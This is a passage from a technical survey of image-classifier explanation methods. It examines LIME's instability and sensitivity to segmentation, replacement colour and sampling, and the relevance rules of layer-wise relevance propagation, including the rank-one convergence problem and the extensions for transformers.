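LIME finds the right regions here, but their coefficients shrink quickly as the segmentation gets finer. Each extra superpixel that the shape falls into halves them, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. If a classifier detects a pedestrian only when all six of the pedestrian's regions are visible, each region would get a coefficient of about 0.03, no more than a patch of pavement that adds 0.03 to the probability by itself.

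Either the zebra's stripes or its mane is enough for a high score, so removing one at a time doesn't lower the score. LIME often removes both together, so it detects their effect. If the output is 1 when either is visible and 0 otherwise, its mean is 3/4 overall and 1 when the stripes are present. The wide-bandwidth formula therefore gives the stripes a weight of 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.5, and the mane gets the same weight.

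However, a detector that needs both stripes and mane would also give each of them 0.5, by the formula for p = 2. The two explanations look identical because they differ only in the constant term of the linear model, which the heatmap does not show. The difference matters a great deal to a safety engineer, because covering the mane would defeat the detector that needs both and leave the other unaffected.

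For a classifier that is a single weighted sum, the limit is simple at any bandwidth:

βⱼ = Σ wᵤ (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ), over the pixels u in region j

where wᵤ is the pixel's weight, xᵤ its value and x̄ᵤ the value that replaces it. This has the same form as Integrated Gradients with the replacement image as the baseline, and for smooth networks the two methods often highlight similar regions.

### How many altered copies are enough

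Garreau and Mardaoui also prove how many copies guarantee a stable result. For an output between 0 and 1, the coefficients are within ε of their limit with probability at least 1 − η if

n ≥ 2²¹ d⁷ e^(4/ν²) log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of superpixels. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, 4/ν² is 64, and e⁶⁴ is about 6 × 10²⁷. For 60 superpixels, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the bound calls for about 3 × 10⁴⁹ copies. The default is 1,000.

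The bound is thus of no practical use at this setting, and Garreau and Mardaoui say it provides poor control when d is large or ν is small. But 1,000 copies may still be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that number was enough for the shape detectors. Whether it is enough for a particular network and photograph has to be tested by experiment.

### Features that no region can express

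The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole image, such as its tint or overall brightness. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". With mean-colour replacement, every altered copy stays sepia, so the output hardly changes. With a grey fill, each replaced region would remove some of the tint, and the weight would spread over the whole picture without identifying the cause. The default display could still highlight five regions, so a low R² may be the only warning.

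Mean replacement also fails on regions of uniform colour. A plain black patch stays black when replaced with its mean colour, so the copies with and without the region are nearly identical and its coefficient is close to zero, even if the classifier depends on it. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this follows from their formula. Integrated Gradients similarly gives zero attribution to pixels that match its baseline, but here the baseline is each region's own mean colour.

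The replacement can even change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose the two darkest pixels of the four-pixel classifier, with values 24 and 2 and weights 0.1 and 2.0, form one superpixel. With a black fill, its coefficient for the cat score is 2.4 + 4.0 = 6.4, so the region counts as evidence for a cat. If both pixels are instead replaced by their mean, 13, the coefficient is 0.1 × 11 + 2.0 × (−11) = −20.9, and the region counts as evidence against a cat.

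To find real photographs where mean replacement fails, Chaves inspected 5,500 images by eye, ran LIME on roughly 400 suspicious ones, and found 12 in which the default explanation missed the most important part. In one, a tarantula lay entirely within a single superpixel. Filling that superpixel with its mean colour left a black, spider-shaped patch, and "tarantula" remained among the network's top five labels. Filling it with the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels removed every spider label from the top five.

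Chaves then tried other fills on the 12 images. The median of the neighbouring superpixels' colours produced good explanations for 11. The exception was a sticking plaster, which looked like a plaster whatever its colour. A generative model that filled the gaps with plausible background succeeded on all 12. Agarwal and Nguyen had introduced this approach as LIME-G.

These successes depend partly on judgement, since Chaves decided by eye which regions should matter. A second test measured how far the probability fell after replacing the top five regions. For a warplane, it fell by 0.13 with default LIME and by 0.59 with the neighbours' median colour. But each method used its own fill, so default LIME's drop may be smaller partly because mean replacement is milder, rather than because it chose worse regions.

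On 500 ordinary photographs, neither alternative was clearly better than the default, but the choice of fill affected which regions LIME ranked highest. Chaves measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared regions divided by the number in either list. The median overlap between default LIME's top five regions and each alternative's was slightly above 0.4, or about three regions in common, compared with 0.04 for a random guess. For some photographs, the overlap was zero.

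### The choice of superpixels

LIME can expose a shortcut that fills whole regions, such as the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment, but it can easily miss a small one. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained on a collection of scanned documents to sort them into types such as invoices and budgets (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*). Earlier work had found that networks trained on this collection often rely on identification codes printed on the page, which happen to correlate with the document type.

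They compared several ways of dividing the page, including the superpixel algorithms quickshift and SLIC, boxes drawn around the text by character-recognition software, and a plain grid of 16 cells. Agreement between runs is the rank correlation between the coefficients of runs that differ only in their random copies. The insertion score measures how quickly the probability rises as regions are added back to a black page, starting with the top-ranked ones. Higher values are better in every column.

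| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Telnoff and colleagues also checked where the identification code ranked in 60 documents. With text boxes, it was the most important region in 15. With SLIC, it reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An engineer using SLIC who looked at the usual five highlighted regions would have missed the shortcut in most of these cases. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merged the small code with the surrounding background.

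Some of the gain in stability comes from having fewer regions. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, agreement between runs dropped to 0.62, lower than with SLIC. The grid of 16 cells was the most stable, but it did worse than both superpixel methods on a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked regions first and records how fast the probability falls. Large cells can mix important content with irrelevant background. They used a black fill and a different weighting from the official package, so the figures apply to LIME with those settings.

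Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared the effects of the segmentation and the random seed, the number that determines which random copies the software generates. They used 1,735 photographs and four classifiers. Changing the number of superpixels made the average insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. But averaging over all the photographs largely cancels out random differences between individual explanations. Bansal and colleagues also found that individual heatmaps often changed when only the seed did.

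One proposed fix is to let people draw regions by hand. *LIMEcraft* combines these with automatic segmentation and recommends consulting an expert in the subject. It reports better results than automatic segmentation when features are noisy or partly covered. Hand-drawn regions help with a shortcut that someone already suspects, but a person who does not suspect the identification code has no reason to draw a box around it. The text boxes isolated the code without anyone having to think of it.

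### Differences between runs

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how much explanations change with the seed by explaining a network's predictions on 100 photographs with ten seeds each. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the top 20 regions from two runs had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies, meaning that the runs shared only 11 or 12 of the 20. R² was close to zero, so the linear model explained almost none of the variation in the outputs.

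They trace the problem to the weights, whose formula measures distance by the number of replaced regions. With 20 regions, a copy with one replaced gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half of them replaced gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. The regression then has almost nothing to fit, and the penalty on large coefficients pushes them all towards zero, so their ranking depends on chance. The documentation for DEEL-AI's version of LIME contains a similar warning that a badly scaled kernel width drives the weights towards zero.

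This result may be less severe with the official package's current defaults. The package uses cosine distance, which gives a half-replaced copy a weight of 0.50. In one comparison by Chaves, the package and a separate implementation each drew 1,000 random copies of a photograph of a lion, and they agreed on the six most important regions. The comparison covers only one photograph, but it suggests that the weighting formula strongly affects stability. The package's explanations can also vary because it picks a random seed for the segmentation unless the user sets one.

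Tan and colleagues propose building the weighting into the sampling. Their method keeps each region with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth, and then counts all copies equally. It has the same limit as their version of LIME, and they report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 copies. But at a bandwidth of 0.25, this formula replaces a region only about once in nine million draws. Nearly every copy would then be the untouched photograph, and runs could agree simply because none of them measured the effect of replacing a region. The results at larger bandwidths are more informative, and there too the new sampling needed fewer copies than LIME for similar stability.

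Another version adds random noise to the image, so it needs no replacement colour, but it no longer measures the effect of removing a region. Tan and colleagues show that SmoothGrad is a special case of their framework, so this version of LIME measures something closer to what saliency maps measure.

LIME also has difficulty when an image is divided into many superpixels. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that a classifier may barely recognise anything in photographs with half their regions missing. The classifier's outputs then vary too little for the regression to distinguish the regions, and all the coefficients come out similar. The paper proposes stratified sampling, which draws copies from separate groups to ensure that the sample includes rare but informative ones.

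The problem also occurs with tabular data. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from breast cancer data, selecting the top five features each time, and found that only three appeared consistently. It also notes that users cannot easily tell in advance how many samples LIME needs. According to Tan and colleagues, S-LIME's remedy uses statistical tests to decide when to stop sampling, which takes much more computing time.

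Fixing LIME's random seed makes an explanation reproducible but hides its instability. An engineer who wants to rely on a highlighted region can run LIME with several seeds and at least two segmentations, and check whether the region still ranks near the top.

### Why SP-LIME does not summarise image classifiers

Nobody can inspect thousands of local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore developed SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of predictions to represent the model as a whole. It starts with a table W that has one row per example and one column per feature, and whose entries are the sizes of LIME's weights. The importance of feature j is

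I(j) = √(Σ |W(i, j)|), summed over the examples i

SP-LIME then looks for a set of examples, no larger than the user has time to read, whose explanations together cover the most important features. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the example that most increases the total importance of the features covered. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

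The table only makes sense if each column represents the same feature in every row. This holds for text, where the word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but not for images, where superpixel 12 may be sky in one photograph and a wheel in the next. Adding up its weights across photographs would be meaningless. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested describing superpixels by properties that can be compared between images, such as colour histograms, but left this to future work. Even then, a histogram might group a grey coat with a grey road, because different objects can have similar colours.

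### Running costs

Nearly all of LIME's running time is spent running the classifier on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues needed around 10 minutes per image for a large network in 2016. Chaves later measured about 3 minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor and about 1 minute on a server with one, both with 1,000 copies. Filling the removed regions with a generative model raised the server's time to 6 minutes.

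The default number of copies varies between software libraries, from 25 in OpenXAI's *Lime* to 150 in DEEL-AI's version, 1,000 in the official package and 5,000 in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*. Two people who report using "LIME with default settings" may therefore have used very different numbers of copies.

On modern hardware, the time LIME takes depends mainly on how fast the classifier runs. At 500 images per second, classifying 1,000 altered copies of an image takes two seconds, and repeating the analysis with ten random seeds takes 20. If the classifier is an online service that charges per request, those ten runs require paying for 10,000 classifications to explain one photograph.

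## Layer-wise relevance propagation and the division of the class score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score for one image among its pixels. A forward pass through the network records the output of every neuron. A backward pass then distributes the class score layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. LIME needs about a thousand altered copies of a photograph, whereas LRP runs the network only on the original. However, LRP requires access to the network's internals.

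### The conservation principle

The share that a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance, R. Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to be the same in every layer:

S(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (pixels)

Each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it.

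Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. In one demonstration, Bach and colleagues trained an older type of classifier, based on counts of local image patterns, to detect polygons in small tiles that could also contain circles. The heatmap was positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere, although the training labels did not include the shapes' positions.

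Conservation alone does not settle how to divide the score. Bach and colleagues stress that they define LRP as a set of constraints and not as an algorithm, and that a division can satisfy the constraints without meaning anything. Their counterexample is a classifier that is a single weighted sum. Suppose each input receives a share of the score in proportion to the absolute size of its term:

Rᵢ = S(x) × |wᵢxᵢ| / Σ |wₖxₖ|

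For the four-pixel classifier, the terms are 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0, and the cat score is −96.8. This formula gives the pixels −8.1, −84.0, −1.7 and −2.9, which add up to the score apart from rounding. But it counts every pixel as evidence against a cat, including the three that raised the score. Bach and colleagues prefer to give each pixel its own term plus an equal part of the constant 1.1. The pixels then get about 11.5, −115.2, 2.7 and 4.3, which also add up to −96.8 and have the same signs as the terms.

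The sign of a relevance value also depends on what a score of zero means. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, so zero means maximal uncertainty. Zero does not have this meaning in a network with many classes. A pixel that stands out for "pedestrian" may have raised the score for "cyclist" just as much, as with a saliency map of the class score.

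### Rules for splitting a neuron's relevance

In a deep network, the same freedom exists at every neuron, so the heatmap depends on the rule for splitting relevance. Let zᵢ be the contribution of input i to a neuron (its value times its weight), and let z⁺ and z⁻ be the positive and negative parts of the contributions. For a neuron with relevance R and no bias (the constant added to its weighted sum), the main rules are:

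- Basic rule: Rᵢ = R × zᵢ / Σ z
- Epsilon rule: Rᵢ = R × zᵢ / (Σ z ± ε), where ε takes the same sign as the sum
- Gamma rule: Rᵢ = R × (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / Σ (z + γz⁺)
- Alpha-beta rule: Rᵢ = R × (α zᵢ⁺ / Σ z⁺ − β zᵢ⁻ / Σ z⁻), with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues wrote the last condition as α + β = 1 with a negative β, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the same rule as α = 2, β = 1 in today's notation.

The table shows the rules applied to two neurons, each with a relevance of 3. The first has contributions of 4 and −1. The second has contributions of 4 and −3.9, which almost cancel out.

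| Rule | Contributions 4 and −1 | Contributions 4 and −3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4, −1 | 120, −117 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3, −0.75 | 10.9, −10.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.43, −0.43 | 5.85, −2.85 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 6, −3 | 6, −3 |

The basic rule gives each input of the first neuron relevance equal to its contribution. Applying the rule throughout a ReLU network produces the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input. When contributions almost cancel, as in the second neuron, the rule divides by a number close to zero and the relevances become very large. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) demonstrate this in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* with a small network trained on handwritten digits against uneven grey backgrounds. The network classified 91% of its validation images correctly, but Nyiri and Gibaru judged that the pixels the basic rule ranked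 highest were not representative of what had determined the label.

The epsilon rule avoids the explosion but does not conserve relevance. For the first neuron, the shares add up to 2.25, so 0.75 of the relevance disappears. For the second, 2.73 of the 3 disappears. This loss can be an advantage, because a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel out then passes on little relevance.

The gamma rule conserves the total while favouring positive contributions. As γ grows, it approaches the rule with alpha 1 and beta 0, or the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. Both versions of the alpha-beta rule in the table treat the two neurons identically, although the opposing evidence is nearly four times as strong in the second. They fix the total positive and negative relevance in advance and use the contributions only to divide each total.

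Under the basic rule, a neuron's bias also receives a share of the relevance, so in the four-pixel classifier the pixels receive −97.9 in total and the constant receives 1.1. A deep network has biases in every layer. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, found that on VGG-16, a convolutional network often used in such studies, the rules differ in how much of the output they assign to the biases. Conservation can therefore hold exactly even when the pixels account for only part of the score.

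### Why practitioners mix rules

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) acknowledges that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. Montavon and colleagues report that alpha 2, beta 1 worked well on one convolutional network, while alpha 1, beta 0 was more stable on a deeper one. Practitioners now usually change the rule from layer to layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and a special rule for pixels near the input. Another common approach uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) attributes this approach to Kohlbrenner and colleagues.

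Nyiri and Gibaru explain why such mixtures are used. In the upper layers, epsilon absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. In the lower layers, gamma gives a smoother map, which matters because these layers are close to the heatmap that people will see. This reason for using gamma concerns plausibility more than faithfulness.

The special rule for pixels, called z-B, takes account of the lowest value l and the highest value h that a pixel can have:

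Rᵢ = R × (xᵢwᵢ − lwᵢ⁺ − hwᵢ⁻) / Σ (xₖwₖ − lwₖ⁺ − hwₖ⁻)

This solves a problem with multiplying the gradient by the input, which gives black pixels an attribution of zero. For a black pixel on a scale from 0 to 255 with a weight of −0.5, the contribution xw is 0, but the numerator is 127.5, because the pixel could have been white and would then have lowered the neuron's output. A black ball on a white background can therefore receive relevance.

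Some users apply a flat rule to the lowest layer, dividing each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) says that this makes heatmaps easier to read with minimal loss of fidelity. However, the rule ignores the weights that the network learned in that layer.

Users can choose rules that produce the results they hope for. Montavon and colleagues recommend that dissatisfied users try more rules and keep those that do best in a test called pixel-flipping, which removes the most relevant pixels first and records how fast the score falls. If an engineer selects a rule this way, the same test result is no longer independent evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote a 2019 overview of LRP that advises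 users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Following that advice could favour heatmaps that look right over those that reflect the model.

To avoid such choices, Nyiri and Gibaru propose a rule with no adjustable settings. It divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of their contributions, so the denominator never approaches zero. The total relevance is then correct only up to a multiplying factor, so the map ranks pixels more than it divides the score.

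### What LRP assumes about the network

LRP needs a rule for every type of layer in the network. Relevance usually passes unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the neuron with that value. Montavon and colleagues instead recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the values, so that the heatmap does not change abruptly when another neuron's value narrowly becomes the largest. In the backward pass, Bach and colleagues skip layers that rescale their inputs.

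Layer-wise relevance propagation does not require a differentiable network. Bach and colleagues point out that their formulas apply even to neurons whose output jumps, where a gradient would be undefined or useless. The output must depend on a sum of contributions that can be used to divide the relevance.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method meant to reduce the work of writing rules for each new architecture. It attaches rules to the individual operations in the graph that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients. Although the paper calls it "model-agnostic", the method still requires white-box access.

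LRP also works better on some networks than on others. Montavon and colleagues recommend convolutional ReLU networks with few fully connected layers, average-pooling instead of max-pooling, and biases that are zero or negative. If no suitable trained model exists, they suggest training one. A researcher who wants to understand a dataset may be able to do this, but an engineer assessing a classifier already in use has to explain that classifier, whatever its architecture.

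### The deep Taylor justification

Deep Taylor decomposition, which *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced, is an attempt to derive the rules from a mathematical principle. An ordinary Taylor decomposition compares the image x with a root point x̃, a nearby image for which the score is zero:

S(x) ≈ Σ gᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient at x̃

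Ideally, the root point would be the same photograph with only the object removed, so that the background would receive no relevance. Such a point is hard to find in a deep network because the gradient is noisy and the nearest root may differ from the image only by a change too small to see. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore treats each neuron separately and searches for a root in that neuron's input space.

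For the neuron with contributions of 4 and −1, for example, one way to bring the output to zero is to reduce the first input until its contribution is 1 and leave the second input unchanged. The output falls by 3, entirely because of the first input, so the relevances are 3 and 0, the same as for alpha 1, beta 0. If several inputs have positive contributions, the method shrinks them all by the same proportion, which again reproduces the rule.

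To repeat the step in the next layer down, the derivation has to assume that each neuron's relevance equals its output multiplied by a positive constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that this factor is approximately constant because the neuron's output affects it only indirectly, through two nested sums. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no single constant can hold for all inputs. The factor could be constant locally if the root stays in the actual input's linear region, the surrounding set of inputs where the network has the same gradient, but the rules don't ensure that the root stays there.

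Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the rules place their root points in the correct region, using a three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 inputs. Every rule they tried placed some root points outside it, and with the gamma rule only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input. Because the network was tiny and untrained, the percentage is weak evidence about real classifiers, but a single counterexample shows that the rules do not guarantee the condition. Sixt and Landgraf expect the rules to do worse on deeper networks because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

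Their main objection is that the theory permits too many explanations. They prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, much like the gradient methods it was meant to improve on. If the roots may vary with the input, one can justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots. Deriving the z-plus rule from the theory is therefore no reason to prefer it to other rules.

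Rules that favour positive contributions produce more stable maps. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16, the map from the basic rule changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. A stable map is easier to use, but a method could also be stable because it responds to little in the network.

### Why positive-only rules lose track of the class

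*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) shows that the z-plus rule has this weakness. At each layer, the rule multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix, a table of the shares of each upper neuron's relevance that go to each lower neuron. All the shares are zero or positive. Multiplying by one such matrix for every layer produces the heatmap.

To see the effect of repeated multiplication, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 40% to the second. The second passes 30% to the first neuron below and 70% to the second. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another starts with all of it on the second.

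| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.43, 0.57 |

After five layers, the two explanations are the same to two decimal places, although their starting points were opposite. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix. Multiplying any list by a rank-one matrix gives the same pattern, with only its overall size or sign changed. Heatmap software usually rescales the values before displaying them, which removes the difference in size. The upper layers, which decide between the classes, therefore have almost no influence on the heatmap.

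Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem does not establish how far the process has gone when relevance reaches the pixels. Sixt and colleagues measured this on VGG-16, using alpha 1, beta 0 to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371, too small for a person to tell which map explained the cat and which the dog.

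They repeated the comparison on 200 photographs, using the maps for the correct class and a random class. Structural similarity was very close to 1, the value for identical pictures, for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Randomising the later layers' weights also left the maps from the converging methods almost unchanged.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that, when the z-plus rule was applied to three well-known networks, the maps changed from photograph to photograph but highlighted the same foreground objects whichever class they were supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because standard test pictures usually contain a single object and it is easy to blame an odd heatmap on the network.

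The basic rule avoids this problem because it keeps negative contributions and amounts to a gradient method. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME also avoid it, as does DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Allowing some negative relevance is not always enough to prevent convergence. In their tests, the rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 still converged. With alpha 5 and beta 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50, a deeper network. Large values of alpha and beta also made the maps noisy.

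### Replies to the rank-one result

The most practical reply is a composite rule, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The basic rule preserves the difference between classes until relevance reaches the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported that the resulting maps do change with the class, and Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 they also change when the network's weights are random. But convergence begins again where the alpha-beta rule is used. The upper layers can make whole areas brighter or darker but cannot change which details stand out within an area. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 by 8 grid, the class affects the heatmap only through the brightness of 64 cells.

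Whether the composite rule prevents global convergence depends on the architecture. Sixt and colleagues found that it failed to do so in ResNet-50. That network averages over its entire last convolutional layer, so the backward pass starts with the same pattern at every location. Its later convolutional layers also work on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, where small filters soon mix information from the whole image.

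Another approach subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the target class. The result looks more specific to the class, but it is the small difference between two maps produced by the same converging process. Sixt and colleagues do not consider the underlying problem solved.

Arras and colleagues further defended the alpha 1, beta 0 rule by testing it on questions about objects in artificial scenes, where the correct answer was known. The rule highlighted the right objects particularly well, and they suggested that the rank-one effect might become dominant only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, then compared 1,000 heatmaps for the right answer, a wrong answer and a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but explaining the wrong answer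 instead of the right one left the map visually unchanged.

They attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question's text with the image features during the forward pass. Features that match the question become more active, and LRP divides relevance according to activity. The map can therefore highlight the object the question asks about without reflecting how the final layers produced the answer. Retraining those layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change the explanation.

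Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that methods such as z-plus LRP and guided backpropagation show which information from the image the network uses, rather than scoring the pixels. These methods filter out negative terms, which makes their heatmaps line up with the input image. Zheng et al. prove that for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough neurons, the heatmap is approximately the image. This explains why the heatmaps show recognisable outlines and are insensitive to randomised weights. It is less helpful as a defence of the methods, because the heatmap would look meaningful even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

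Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, treat the same insensitivity as a form of robustness. They prove that under the alpha-beta rule, the size of the attributions has a bound that does not depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the bounds for gradients and the epsilon rule do. In their view, this explains why LRP maps change little when researchers randomise a model's parameters.

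The result also gives the number of altered copies of an image a user must average to get a stable map. When beta is 0, averaging 185 copies is enough to bring a pixel's share within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability. This guarantee is weak, because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and the mean share per pixel is about 0.00002. When beta is 1 and the network has 16 layers, the same formula gives about 2 × 10²¹ copies, though in practice the averages may settle with far fewer. The bounds limit how large the relevances can be but do not show that they depend on the right class.

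Gibaru and Nyiri give LRP a new mathematical foundation by treating relevance as a flow through the network. The flow must conserve total relevance and stay as close as possible to a reference flow, which the user derives from the network's activations. The basic, z-plus and alpha-beta rules then differ only in their reference flow. This formulation replaces a collection of formulas with a single optimisation problem, but it does not determine which reference flow is correct, so Bach and colleagues' point about conservation still holds.

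The framework led to a new rule, in which more active neurons send more of their relevance to positive contributions. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network whose internal values can be negative, the new rule conserved the output and had the highest faithfulness score of the rules tested. The z-plus rule lost part of the output. Gibaru and Nyiri also found that, on VGG-16, the rules differ in how much their maps depend on the class.

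### Concept relevance propagation

An ordinary LRP heatmap shows where the relevance ends up but not which learned patterns it passed through. If a heatmap marks a pedestrian's legs, the network might have responded to their shape, to the texture of the trousers or to the stripes of the crossing behind them. Montavon and colleagues note that relevance propagation can separate such patterns by keeping only the relevance that flows through a chosen neuron or channel.

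Concept relevance propagation (CRP) builds on this filtering. It runs the backward pass from the class score down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all channels except one to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows that channel's part in the prediction. The standard rules only multiply relevance by fixed shares, so the heatmaps for all the channels of a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. CRP therefore splits the ordinary heatmap into parts, and any fault in the rules carries over to them. The channels are unlabeled, so a person has to work out what pattern each one responds to.

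*Revealing Hidden Context Bias* extends CRP from classification to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and to object detection, which draws boxes around objects. In these tasks a network can rely on an object's surroundings even though its output appears to concern only the object. The paper applies the z-plus rule to all convolutional layers in most of its models because the rule gives clear heatmaps with little noise. For some visual examples from one detector, it uses the gamma rule and reports that the heatmaps were stable and more faithful. Given what Sixt and colleagues found, heatmaps made with the z-plus rule may show where a channel's pattern lies in the image more reliably than they show why the network preferred one class.

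Gibaru and Nyiri asked which internal channels carry the relevance of a given region. They used VGG-16 and 200 photographs of cats and dogs with the heads and bodies marked. The heads received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the bodies, through largely different channels. One of the two rules they used was z-plus, and the part of the result that depends on it cannot by itself show that the head decides between "cat" and "dog".

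### Rules for transformers

The original rules do not cover some operations in vision transformers. In self-attention, the network multiplies an attention weight by a value from another patch, and both numbers depend on the image. If the two numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but they are not added together, so there are no separate terms to show how much of the 6 belongs to each.

Early adaptations applied LRP to only part of the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of a machine-translation model's attention heads, which each compute a separate set of attention weights, but did not propagate relevance back to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the blocks of ordinary neurons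 between them, where much of the computation happens.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for the remaining operations. When attention multiplies two numbers, it assigns half the relevance to each. This conserves the total, but equal halves are again a convention. The method is also cheap to run. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses it to analyse forecasting models, describes an efficient version that multiplies the input by a modified gradient:

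R(x) = x × modified gradient of the output

The modifications affect only the backward pass through attention, normalisation and other non-linear steps, so a single backward pass is enough.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that these rules are incomplete because they leave out positional attribution. A transformer receives the position and content of each patch or word, and an explanation should account for both. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines disagreements between LRP and the effect of removing one input at a time. These disagreements do not necessarily mean that LRP is wrong, because dividing a score and removing an input measure different things. However, a user cannot assume that a patch's relevance equals the amount by which the score would fall without it.

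AttnLRP performed well in a comparison by Yuan, Wang and colleagues, *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026). They tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering questions about images. They ran deletion and insertion tests on the image patches and tracked the probability of the model's original response. The table gives results for MMStar, one of six sets of test questions. The last two columns come from ranking image patches together with the words of the question.

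| Method | Image only: insertion (higher is better) | Image only: deletion (lower is better) | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

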